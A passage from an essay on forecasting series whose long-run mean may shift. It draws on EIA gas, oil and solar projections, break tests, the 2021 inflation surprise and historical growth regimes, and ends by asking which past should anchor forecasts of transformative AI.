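In 2010, two years into the shale boom, the EIA was still projecting that US gas output would stay near 20 trillion cubic feet a year for a decade. In some years output exceeded even the agency's High Oil and Gas Supply case, which allowed for faster technical progress. The boom also made forecasts of gas trade and coal power wrong. In 2005 the EIA projected that the United States would import a net 8.1 trillion cubic feet of gas in 2021, but the country exported a net 3.9 trillion that year. Cheap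 gas displaced coal in power stations, and 98 percent of the projections of coal-fired electricity made since 2007 were too high.

### Which errors came from the shift

Across all editions from 1994 to 2022, the EIA's projections of inflation-adjusted prices missed by an average of 46.9 percent for gas and 45.6 percent for oil, but its projections of total energy consumption missed by 9.2 percent. Consumption changes slowly because people keep cars, boilers and factories for many years, so a forecast that stays close to the past does well.

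Much of the price error is ordinary volatility, since the long-run level rarely moves far in a year, yet the typical error one year after a projection's first year was 20 to 25 percent for both gas and oil. Over ten years, the typical error grew to a factor of 1.9 for gas and 2.2 for oil. In logarithms, the ten-year error for gas was 3.1 times the one-year error, close to the √10 (3.2) expected from a random walk. If gas prices had reverted to a level that the EIA knew, the errors would have stopped growing after a few years.

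The 2008 edition's gas price forecasts were too high in every year from 2009 to 2021, by a factor of 1.9 on average. When errors are measured in logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving count equally, this average overestimate accounts for 88 percent of the mean squared error over those years. The remaining 12 percent comes from the price moving up and down around its new level.

The fall in costs from shale explains only part of the 88 percent. The EIA had also raised its projections during the expensive years before 2008, treating a temporary spike as lasting. The 1996 to 2001 editions had erred in the other direction, and every gas price they projected for 2000 to 2008 was too low, often by half. These two long runs of one-sided errors offset each other in the EIA's overall count, so the bias looks mild, with 58 percent of all its gas projections too high and 42 percent too low.

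### Oil from 1973 to 2014

Oil prices have had larger shocks than gas prices but less clear-cut shifts in their mean. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, after Arab producers cut supplies, and more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil prices enter a new era of increased volatility* reports that for most of this period OPEC, the exporters' cartel, set the price and let its output vary. High prices led to new oil fields and lower consumption, as the theory predicts, but Saudi Arabia held the price up by cutting its own output until 1986, when it stopped doing so and the price collapsed. A forecast in 1974 that the price would return to its earlier mean would have been wrong for about twelve years.

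From 2003 to 2008 the average price of imported oil in the United States rose from $28 a barrel to $93, as demand from China and other emerging economies grew faster than supply. The EIA first treated the rise as temporary. The 2005 edition of its Annual Energy Outlook projected that the price would fall from $35 in 2004 to $25 in 2010, in 2003 dollars. The 2010 figure was 62 percent too low. The 2013 edition, published after two years of prices above $100, projected about $94 for 2016, in 2011 dollars. The price fell by more than half after mid-2014, as American shale oil production grew and OPEC declined to cut output. It averaged $39 in 2016, so the projection was 161 percent too high.

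Like the CBO with interest rates, the EIA stopped forecasting a return to its old price level shortly before the price moved back towards it. *Uncertainty, Expectations, and Fundamentals*, a study from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, models how this happens. In the model, the longer the price stays above what investors expected, the less they believe in a quick return, and the closer their long-term forecast moves to the current price. Jeremy Grantham concluded in 2011 that commodities had become permanently scarcer. The economist Julian Simon had once won a bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who held a similar belief.

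The old level was wrong too, because from 2015 to 2021 oil cost about a third more, on average, than the 2005 edition had projected. In 2011 it had cost 3.4 times as much as projected. Most of the rise was therefore temporary, though prolonged, and a smaller part lasted. No one could have told the two parts apart in 2011 from the price alone.

### The Iran war of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, had averaged $69 a barrel in 2025. The EIA raised its forecast of the 2026 average from $58 in February to $79 in March, according to Oil & Energy's *Post-Iran Incursion Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). McCartney, Somasekhar and Cavale (2026), in *Brent to trade above $95 for next two months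 on Iran war*, reported that the agency expected the price to return to about $70 by the end of the year.

The table compares the price with the EIA's monthly outlook. It uses the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for July and the Oil & Gas Journal's reports on the April, May, June, August and September editions.

| Month | Average Brent price | EIA outlook published that month |
|---|---|---|
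| March | $103 | Above $95 for two months, then about $70 by year end |
| April | $117 | War over by the end of April, traffic resumes gradually |
| May | $107 | Strait closed until late May |
| June | $85 | Shipments resume in the third quarter |
| July | $84 | Output and trade near pre-war levels by year end |
| August | $91 | Severe constraints until the end of August |
| September | $114 | Disruption eases gradually, average of $90 for the second half |

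The EIA treated the war as a temporary shock throughout and repeatedly had to push back the date of the recovery. For a few weeks it seemed right. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the conflict, and Brent fell to $69 on 2 July. Then attacks on tankers resumed. EIA's November outlook (2026) reports that the price averaged $124 in October, the highest since July 2022. Brent would have to average about $64 in November and December to match the September forecast of $90 for the second half of the year.

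These errors are weak evidence about the long-run level of oil prices. The EIA misjudged how long the war would last, and it had no earlier closure of the strait to learn from. When discussing the April outlook, the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, said of the strait that "we've never seen it reopen" (S&P Global, 2026). High prices cannot increase supply from producers who have no way to ship their oil, so the usual pull towards the mean cannot resume until tankers can move again.

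A no-change forecast would not have been reliable either. One based on April's average of $117 would have been $33 too high for July and $7 too low for October. In May the EIA forecast an average of $79 for 2027, $10 above the 2025 average, according to the Institute for Energy Research (2026), an advocacy group. The EIA therefore expected the price to fall most of the way back to its old level, but that forecast can't be tested until the war ends.

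### Solar power and trend anchors

Solar panels have no deposit to run down and no fuel to buy. Factories make them, and manufacturers get better at it with practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law, as economists now call it, is

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

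where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, and if cumulative production doubles every three years, it falls by about 7 percent a year.

A long-run average is useless for forecasting such a series. Suppose a cost has fallen by 15 percent a year for ten years, from 100 to 20. Its average over that period is about 46, so a forecaster who expected a return to that average would predict that the cost will more than double. The no-change forecast, which did well for oil, would be too high by a factor of 2.3 after five years and 5 after ten. The errors would all be in the same direction even though the process had not changed, because the forecaster had chosen the wrong kind of mean.

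Professional modellers made a milder version of this mistake. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year and never exceeded 6 percent, but the cost fell by about 15 percent a year. Over a decade, 2.6 percent a year cuts the cost by less than a quarter, while 15 percent a year cuts it by four-fifths. The modellers knew that solar power was getting cheaper, but they assumed that the fall would soon slow.

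Way and colleagues instead extrapolated the historical relationship between cost and cumulative production, and based their range of uncertainty on how well the same method would have forecast the costs of more than 50 other technologies. They found no comparable long-run decline in the prices of oil, coal and gas, which after inflation were close to their levels of more than a century earlier. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that fuel prices will stay near their historical level over very long periods, but for solar it is better to start by assuming that the trend will continue.

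The EIA's projections of solar power were also usually too low. In its 2022 retrospective, the agency found that its projections of American solar generation since 2007 had missed by 46 percent on average, and four out of five were too low. For wind, the average miss was 29 percent. Falling costs were only part of the reason. The Reference case also assumed that tax credits for wind and solar would expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending them. The EIA acknowledged that where technology costs or policies change radically, its method has "statistical biases as a feature of the case design". Solar was also a small industry at the start, so modest errors in the amount of electricity became large percentage errors.

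Underestimating production and overestimating cost reinforce each other. Under Wright's law, cost falls as cumulative production grows, so a forecaster who expects few panels to be built will also expect them to stay expensive, and the high cost then justifies the forecast of few panels. If the growth of production slows, cost also falls more slowly, and a forecaster who has simply extended the yearly rate of decline will be too optimistic. While production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and a constant yearly decline fit the past equally well, so the data cannot show which one to trust until the growth rate changes.

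Trends also mislead when nothing sustains them. In Bernard and colleagues' comparison, the curved trend for gas had a mean squared error nearly three times that of the no-change forecast, because it projected a past bend in the price into the future. Solar panels have a known reason to keep getting cheaper as long as factories keep producing more of them, whereas the gas trend was based only on a pattern in past prices.

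## Telling a lasting shift from a long deviation

When a series has stayed away from its average for several years, a forecaster has to decide whether the average has moved or the series is just slow to come back. More data will eventually settle this, but for many series that economists forecast, that can take decades.

### How many observations it takes

Suppose a series has fluctuated around a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Then something happens that might have raised the mean to 12, and a forecaster gives this a 2 percent chance. The odds against a shift are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of a shift, after each new value, by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing that value if the mean is 12, divided by its probability if the mean is still 10. If the values follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of the ratio is

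(12 − 10) × (value − 11) / 2² = (value − 11) / 2

A value of 13 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A value of 9 divides them by the same amount, and a value of 11, halfway between the two means, leaves them unchanged.

If the mean is 12, each observation adds 0.5 on average to the logarithm of the odds. The logarithm starts at −ln 49, or −3.89, and even odds correspond to zero, so reaching them takes 3.89 / 0.5 = 7.8 observations, or about eight. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 14.

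Eight values after the mean has shifted, luck would leave about one forecaster in six putting the chance of a shift below 6 percent, and about one in six putting it above 95 percent. False alarms are rare, though. If the mean is still 10, the chance that the odds of a shift ever reach even is at most 1 in 49.

This calculation assumes that the values are independent, so that this year's value says nothing about next year's except through the mean. Most economic series are persistent. If the series follows the standard model with f = 0.9, a high value this year makes a high value likely next year whichever mean is right, so the forecaster learns only from the part of next year's value that this year's does not predict. The two means give forecasts for next year that differ by only (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2. The variance of the yearly shocks is 2² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.76. Each observation therefore adds

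0.2² / (2 × 0.76) = 0.026

to the logarithm of the odds, one nineteenth of the 0.5 that an independent value adds. The general fraction is (1 − f) / (1 + f), here 0.1 / 1.9. Even odds now take 3.89 / 0.0263 = 148 observations. The table repeats the calculation for larger shifts and for a series with moderate persistence.

| Size of shift | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one standard deviation) | 8 | 23 | 148 |
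| 4 (two) | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| 6 (three) | 1 | 3 | 16 |

Collecting data more often adds almost no information about the mean. A yearly persistence of 0.9 corresponds to a monthly persistence of about 0.991, so twelve monthly values are almost exactly as informative as one yearly value.

All these figures assume that the forecaster knows the old mean, the standard deviation, f, and the timing and size of the possible shift. Real forecasters have to estimate these, so they take longer to detect a shift. Small shifts are hard to detect, but they cause smaller forecast errors. In the earlier example, where the mean moved from 10 to 15 and f was 0.8, a forecaster who starts with a 2 percent probability of a shift passes the 16 percent threshold for no longer forecasting a full return after six or seven years, and reaches even odds after about eleven.

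### Break tests and switching models

The Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires an economist to name the date of the possible shift in advance. The economist fits one model to the years before that date and another to the years after, then checks whether the pair fits the data better than a single model by more than chance would explain. When only one coefficient can change, the test amounts to dividing the estimated change by its standard error, and a result above 1.96 in absolute value is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

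Economists rarely know the date of a shift. If they search the data for it, Zivot and Andrews's objection to Perron's method applies, and they need a stricter test. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, explains that searching the middle 70 percent of the sample raises the threshold for the test statistic from 1.96 to 2.95. If observations are independent and the old mean is well measured, the statistic for a shift of one standard deviation typically reaches 1.96 after four observations and 2.95 after nine. With f = 0.9, it takes about 73 and 165 observations.

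The Chow test reaches its threshold in four observations instead of eight because it does not use the prior. Suppose the mean has shifted in 20 of 1,000 series, the 2 percent from the example. After four observations, the test flags about 10 of those 20. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 stable series, or 49, so about five in six flags are false.

Leaving out the ends of the sample also causes a delay. With 60 years of data, the search omits the last nine, so it can't date a shift until nine years after it happened. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, who wrote the study of 1929 and 1973, extended the search to several breaks. Their procedure tries every way of dividing the sample into regimes, chooses the one with the smallest squared errors, and tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance. The economist must also set a minimum length for each regime, which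 causes the same kind of delay as in the test on price-earnings ratios.

James Hamilton's 1989 regime-switching model assumes that the economy moves between a few regimes, each with its own mean and persistence, and that the chance of switching in each period is fixed. It estimates these from past data, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the economy is in each regime. It doesn't require a regime to last a minimum length of time. The model works well for recessions, which recur, but badly for a regime that is rare or absent in the data, because there is little or nothing from which to estimate that regime's mean.

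*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that allows for new regimes. At each step, the "run length", or time since the last change, either grows by one or drops to zero, and the method uses the data so far to calculate the probability of every possible run length. It requires an assumed hazard rate, which is the chance of a shift in any given year if none has happened yet.

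A simplified version of the method, with the possible new mean fixed at 12 and a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, shows how the delay arises. After a long run of independent values at 10, the method gives a chance of about 3 percent that the mean has already moved. If the values then change to 12 and stay there, it takes five years to reach even odds that the mean has moved. This is shorter than the eight years in the first calculation because the chance of a shift keeps accumulating.

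With f = 0.9, however, the assumed hazard rate matters more than the data. Without any data, a hazard rate of 2 percent a year implies even odds of a shift after 34 years. If the forecaster observes a value of exactly 10 every year, the odds still become even after about 60 years, because these observations are only weak evidence against a shift.

### The inflation forecasts of 2021

Consumer prices in the United States rose much faster in 2021 than almost anyone had forecast. Monthly inflation, converted to a yearly rate, averaged 6.9 percent. The average forecast made during the year for 2021 inflation was 3.9 percent in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 3.8 percent among Federal Reserve officials and 2.7 percent at the CBO.

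In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) traces the failure to the data forecasters used. The benchmark is the standard model of mean reversion with an extra term for the latest shock, estimated on monthly inflation from 1960 to 2020. Inflation was low or moderate in most of those months, especially during the Great Moderation, the calm decades after the mid-1980s, so the few years of high inflation in the 1970s had little influence on the estimates. With a constant of 0.49 and persistence of 0.86, the model has a long-run mean of 0.49 / 0.14, or 3.5 percent. Estimated only on 1973 to 1980, it has a constant of 0.83, persistence of 0.90 and a mean of about 8.3 percent.

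Stevanović compared this benchmark with several alternatives, using only data up to December 2020 to forecast every month of 2021.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.5% | −3.4 |
| Hamilton's regime-switching model | 3.3% | −3.6 |
| Model whose coefficients drift over time | 1.7% | −5.2 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.0% | −3.9 |
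| Benchmark plus its errors from 1978 | 6.8% | −0.1 |
| Benchmark plus its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.0% | −1.9 |
| Benchmark re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.2% | −0.7 |
| Benchmark with months weighted by similar oil-price growth | 7.8% | +0.9 |

The first of the four corrections is an unusual intercept correction. Stevanović added to the forecast the errors the model would have made from February 1978 to January 1979, when inflation was also rising from a moderate level, rather than the model's latest error. The last correction gives extra weight to past months in which oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a period by hand.

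Break tests would not have helped, because the new regime had produced no data by December 2020. For the same reason, Hamilton's model gave almost no probability to its high-inflation regime. The drifting model did worst because it had adapted to the weak prices of 2020 and so moved in the wrong direction just before inflation took off. Even with new data each month, these methods adjusted slowly. By September 2021 the benchmark still forecast no more than about 5 percent for the rest of the year, and Hamilton's model forecast 3 to 4 percent.

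The corrections depend on choosing the right part of the past. Stevanović re-estimated the benchmark on 56 periods starting between 1970 and 1977 and ending between 1978 and 1984. For 34 of them, the forecast for 2021 was between 5.5 and 8.5 percent, well above the benchmark's. The choice of period mattered more when the correction used errors from past forecasts. Errors from forecasts made between September 1977 and April 1979 gave forecasts of 6 to 8 percent for 2021, but those from 1974 and 1975 made the forecast negative, because inflation fell after the first oil shock. For each of eight other American price indices, one of the methods based on past oil shocks also gave the most accurate forecast, although the best method varied.

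As a further check, Stevanović forecast 1979 inflation from the end of 1978, using the first oil shock as the precedent. Inflation averaged 12.5 percent that year. The unadjusted model forecast 8.0 percent, and adding its errors from 1973 raised the forecast to 12.9. Re-estimating the model on data from 1973 to 1975 gave 9.1, and weighting by oil prices gave 7.7, which was worse than no correction.

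Inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021, so neither test shows how often a forecaster using the 1970s as a guide would have predicted a surge that never came. Hindsight probably also helped with the choice of precedent. Stevanović argues that the signs were visible by December 2020 and reports having used the 1970s to make unusually high forecasts in May 2021. But one of those signs was an index of supply-chain pressure that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first published in January 2022. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to infer that pressure from shipping costs and business surveys.

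Older households forecast inflation better than the professionals at first. In February 2021, before the large price rises, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 percent over the next year, compared with 3.0 percent among those under 40. The gap was nearly two points by mid-year. Stevanović attributes it to older people's memories of the 1970s. But older people had also expected about half a point more inflation than younger people in the years before 2020, when inflation was low, so some of their success came from a habit of expecting high inflation.

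Stevanović also had two AI language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, forecast inflation while playing either an economist who remembered the 1970s or one whose career began in the mid-2000s. With identical data up to January 2021, the older economist forecast 3.9 percent for the year and the younger one 2.4 percent. The gap peaked at 1.7 points with the April data and shrank to 0.4 by October. The models were trained on texts describing what happened in 2021, so Stevanović relies only on the gap, assuming that this knowledge affected both roles equally. That assumption may be wrong, since a prompt that mentions the oil embargo could lead a model to draw on later articles comparing 2021 with the 1970s.

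Consumer prices rose by 7.0 percent during 2021 and 6.5 percent during 2022, but only 3.4 percent during 2023, after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply. The model estimated on data from 1973 to 1980 would have forecast about 8 percent for 2023. The 1970s were a good guide for a year or two, after which the old average was again the better guide. People who called the surge temporary in 2021 underestimated its size and length, but it was much closer to a long deviation than to a permanent shift.

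### Evidence about causes

Evidence from outside the series can change the odds as much as decades of data. In the example with f = 0.9, the forecaster needs 148 years of values to turn odds of 49 to 1 against a shift into even odds. A single fact that is 49 times as likely if the mean has moved as if it hasn't would have the same effect immediately. The rise in American gas output while the price fell was evidence of this kind.

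Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against general-purpose AI models that forecast series of every kind from past values alone, and they give a simple example of why past values may not be enough. The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 might come from a share price that drifts upwards by one each day, or from a machine approaching a target setting of 10. A machine that starts at 1 and 2 and closes the same fraction of the remaining gap at every step would actually continue with 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4, but modest measurement errors would hide the difference. Ten steps after the fifth value, the share price would be near 15 and the machine near 8.3. Anyone who knew which one they were watching could make a good forecast after five observations.

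Dai and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that when outside events drive a series, a model using only past values cannot reduce its error below a certain minimum. They propose judging forecasting methods by "time to recovery", the number of observations a method needs after a break before its errors return to their earlier level. A method that also receives information about the outside event, such as a new law, could in principle recover sooner.

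Economists can disagree about causes for a long time, though. The growth of the American economy became steadier in the 1990s. According to Stock, the standard deviation of yearly GDP growth was 2.7 percent in the 1970s, 2.6 percent in the 1980s and 1.5 percent from 1990 to 2001. Most economists accepted that it had fallen, but whether the fall would last depended on its cause. Better monetary policy or changes in how firms and households operate might keep the economy calm, whereas a lucky run of small shocks could end at any time.

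Stock and his colleague Mark Watson used four models of the economy to estimate how much of the fall came from the Federal Reserve's tougher approach to inflation after about 1980. Their estimates ranged from 26 percent to −10 percent, and the negative figure would mean the new policy made growth slightly less steady. Luck therefore remained a serious possibility. Stock warned forecasters to be ready for a return to more turbulent times, and a severe recession began in December 2007.

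### Announcing a new era too early

People who believe a new era has begun usually have a theory about its causes too. On 15 October 1929 the Yale economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". His reasons included company mergers, industrial research and better management of the money supply. The Dow Jones index had peaked at 381 six weeks earlier. The market crashed later that month, and in July 1932 the index stood at 41, which was 89 percent below its peak. It did not regain that peak until November 1954. CAPE was about 33 in September 1929, more than twice its average for the century up to 1989, and had fallen below 6 by the middle of 1932.

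In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in total, adjusted for inflation, in September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five inflation-adjusted prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

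The bet is weaker evidence for Simon's view than its fame suggests. Metal prices had risen in the 1970s and were high in 1980, so a return to the average favoured Simon whether or not metals were slowly becoming scarcer. Economists who later replayed the bet over ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

Jeremy Grantham returned to the bet in an April 2011 letter to GMO's clients, arguing that the age of cheap resources was over for good. GMO's index of 33 commodities had fallen by about 70 percent after inflation over the century to 2002, then recovered the whole loss in about eight years. Grantham compared each price with its old trend. Iron ore was 4.9 standard deviations above its trend, which should happen about once in 2.2 million tries if deviations follow a bell curve. He concluded that the trend itself had changed, mainly because of demand from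 China and the depletion of the best deposits.

Iron ore cost about $187 a tonne in February 2011 and about $40 in December 2015. Copper and broad indices of commodity prices fell by more than half between early 2011 and early 2016. Grantham was partly right, since iron ore had cost only about $13 a tonne in 2002, under the annual contracts then in use. The old trend had become a poor guide to later prices, though a better one than the price of early 2011.

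The iron ore calculation contained an easy mistake. Odds of 1 in 2.2 million count against the old trend only if the forecaster has correctly modeled how long deviations from it last and how its shocks are distributed, and commodity prices have long booms and far more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. As with dividend yields, the odds also don't show where the new mean is.

Six years later Grantham made a similar argument about shares, and that time the ratio of prices to earnings stayed high. One difference between these cases is whether the proposed cause removed the force that used to bring the series back. Chinese demand made iron ore expensive, but the high price still gave mining companies a reason to dig more, and large new mines in Australia and Brazil opened within a few years. By contrast, an expensive share can stay expensive, and shale drilling lowered the cost that gas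 prices return to. A forecaster who hears that a mean has moved can ask what used to pull the series back and whether that force still works.

### Which cases people remember

Famous examples are a poor guide to how often means shift. Economists have written a great deal about share valuations since the 1990s and interest rates after 2008 because forecasts of a return to normal failed so badly. Few people write about a price that rose, stayed high for three years and came back as expected. Suppose that 20 out of 100 long deviations are lasting shifts, and that books and articles cover 80 percent of the shifts and 10 percent of the rest. Readers will see 16 shifts and 8 returns, and could conclude that two-thirds of long deviations are permanent when the true figure is one-fifth.

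The list of false new eras has the same selection problem. Because the market crashed two weeks later, people still quote Irving Fisher's 1929 remark that stock prices seemed to have reached a permanently high plateau. Correct predictions of a lasting change usually sound unremarkable afterwards, because the new level has become normal. To estimate how often means shift, economists need to choose a set of series before checking whether the series shifted.

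In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994), Stock and Watson selected 76 monthly series to represent the American economy from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They estimated a model that forecasts each series from its own last six months and tested whether the model's coefficients had changed. A test for a single break at an unknown date found one in half of the series at the 5 percent level, whereas chance alone would produce about four. A different test, designed for coefficients that drift gradually, found instability in only 20 percent. The published version (1996) also reported substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models.

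If half of all series break at least once in 35 years, the hazard rate is about 2 percent a year, the same as the prior in the detection example. If only 20 percent do, it is about 0.6 percent. Neither figure is a reliable base rate for location shifts, because the tests respond to a change in any coefficient, including persistence, and the tests most sensitive to shifts in the constant rarely detected any. Stock and Watson also converted most series into growth rates and used monthly changes for interest rates, so a lasting jump in the level of a price or an interest rate appears as a single unusual month, much as it does in a differenced forecast.

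In *Testing for Volatility Changes in U.S. Macroeconomic Time Series*, Sensier and van Dijk (2004) tested 214 American series from 1959 to 1999 for breaks. About 80 percent had a break in volatility, and more than half had a break in the model that predicts each value from earlier ones. The long-run average shifted in 75 of the 214, about a third, which implies roughly a 1 percent chance of a shift per series per year. It shifted in all 16 consumer price series but in only 7 of the 24 production series.

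These hazard rates are less certain than one might expect from the number of series, because many series shifted together. In a wider exercise, Stock and Watson used each of the 76 series to help forecast each of the others, which gave 5,700 pairs. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81. Hundreds of breaks may therefore reflect only a few events, such as the first oil shock and the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation, and that is too few to measure a yearly rate precisely. Stock found no sign of a break between 1959 and 2002 in GDP growth, the series most relevant to forecasts of an economic transformation.

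Stock and Watson also checked whether knowing that the economy was unstable could have helped forecasters. They compared sixteen models forecasting one month ahead, from 1979 to 1993. Models whose coefficients adapt quickly rarely did best. The most reliable approach was to re-estimate an ordinary model each month on all the data so far, which lets the coefficients change slowly. Its errors were within 8.7 percent of the best model's for 99 percent of the 5,700 pairs. Models that never updated their coefficients occasionally did very badly.

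## Which past should a forecast of transformative AI be anchored to?

People who disagreed about CAPE or the price of oil argued over which years of the same series to trust. Forecasters of transformative AI also disagree about which series to use. They have used American growth since the nineteenth century, earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy, world output since the beginning of farming, past predictions of human-level AI, and recent trends in AI. Depending on the choice, a forecaster can expect no acceleration in economic growth this century or explosive growth before 2050.

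### Two percent a year

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since around 1870, through two world wars, the Depression and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), a report for Open Philanthropy, starts from this record. Yields on long-term inflation-protected bonds imply growth of about 2.1 percent a year per person, so investors seem to expect the trend to continue. Someone who anchors on this record expects output per person to double by about 2060.

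Past average growth may overstate what the economy can sustain. Clancy cites the economist Chad Jones, who attributes about half of the growth since the 1950s to changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a larger share of the population working. Without them, growth would be about 1 percent a year, and perhaps 0.3 percent if it depends in the long run on a growing population.

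Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether growth has a constant rate at all. He studies total factor productivity, which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as a technology multiplier on labour and capital. Economists calculate it as the part of growth that is left after subtracting the contributions of those two. Textbooks assume that productivity grows by a fixed percentage:

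next year's productivity = this year's × (1 + g)

Philippon proposes a fixed amount instead:

next year's productivity = this year's + b

With American productivity set to 1 in 1947, b is 0.0245. Productivity therefore grew 2.45 percent a year at first, but only about 1.2 percent a year after 40 years, when it had doubled.

Philippon fitted both rules to data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast productivity through 2019. The fixed-amount rule forecast it well, while the fixed-percentage rule's forecasts were far too high. In a longer test on American data from 1890, the fixed-percentage rule's errors were about a quarter larger than the fixed-amount rule's ten years ahead and 44 percent larger 20 years ahead. The fixed-percentage rule also did worse in each of 23 countries.

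Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same conclusion for the United States, even when they gave the additive rule a low prior. An earlier study of output per person in rich countries, *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016), was less decisive. Its results depended heavily on the sample period, especially on whether it included 2008 to 2013.

The choice of rule changes the long-run forecast. Philippon calculates that, with a constant population, American output would grow by a factor of 2.0 from 2020 to 2060 under the percentage rule (range 1.6 to 2.6) and by a factor of 1.6 under the additive rule (range 1.4 to 1.8). Neither range includes anything like the growth associated with transformative AI, and both rules assume that the current regime continues.

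### How often the regime has changed

The strongest objection to the 2 percent anchor is that the record starts after growth had already sped up several times. Philippon applied Bai and Perron's break test to American productivity since 1890 and found a single break, at about 1933, as factories and homes adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. For earlier years he used British income per person, which goes back to 1252, and found two more breaks. The table sets productivity in both countries to 1 in 1890.

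| Period | Country | Yearly addition to productivity | Addition as a share of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | Britain | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

The British figures are rough, because Philippon had to infer productivity from incomes. People may simply have begun to work longer hours after 1650.

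A forecaster in 1650 with four centuries of data on English incomes would have predicted no growth, based on a much longer record than the one behind today's forecast of 2 percent. A longer sample doesn't solve the problem, because joining the British record to the American one gives average growth of about half a percent a year per person since 1252, which is too high for the years before 1650 and far too low for the past century. New regimes were also hard to recognise. Philippon estimates that a statistician in Britain would not have detected the break of 1830 until about 1850.

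Clancy uses this work to estimate how often the past stops being a good guide. He reads Philippon as finding one break since the industrial revolution, which Clancy dates to 1700, so he puts the hazard rate at one in 300 years, or about 0.3 percent a year. But Philippon also dates a break to about 1830. Counting all three breaks since 1650 gives about 0.8 percent a year, and Philippon's own estimate is 0.5 to 1 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of a break is 6 percent with Clancy's figure and 10 to 18 percent with Philippon's. Three breaks are too few to pin down the rate, since they are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 2.4 percent a year.

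Clancy's total hazard rate is much higher, at 2 percent a year, because he adds 0.08 percent for human extinction and 1.6 percent for transformative AI. He takes the AI figure from the opinions of an Open Philanthropy panel, whose members put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. Four-fifths of his hazard rate therefore comes from judgments about AI, and less than a sixth from the historical frequency of breaks.

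The breaks were also smaller than many definitions of transformative AI require. The breaks of 1830 and 1933 multiplied the yearly addition to productivity by about 4.1 and 3.4. American productivity now grows by about 0.9 percent a year on Philippon's rule, so a break of similar proportions would raise that to between 3 and 4 percent. Output per person would then grow by 4 or 5 percent a year once investment caught up. That would be the fastest sustained growth in American history, but only about half the 10 percent in the definition METR cites.

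### Earlier general-purpose technologies

Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because almost every industry can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them each take time. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

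The history of these technologies supports the delay. According to IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to have much effect on the whole economy. Firms also had to reorganise around each technology, bringing workers into factories for steam and redesigning production lines for electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, about 50 years before Philippon's break in American productivity. A 50-year delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put a productivity break in the 2070s.

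Early data on the use of AI look similar. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that American economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 percent. This evidence does little to help us choose between the competing forecasts, because someone who expects a sharp break in the 2030s would also have expected an ordinary economy in early 2026.

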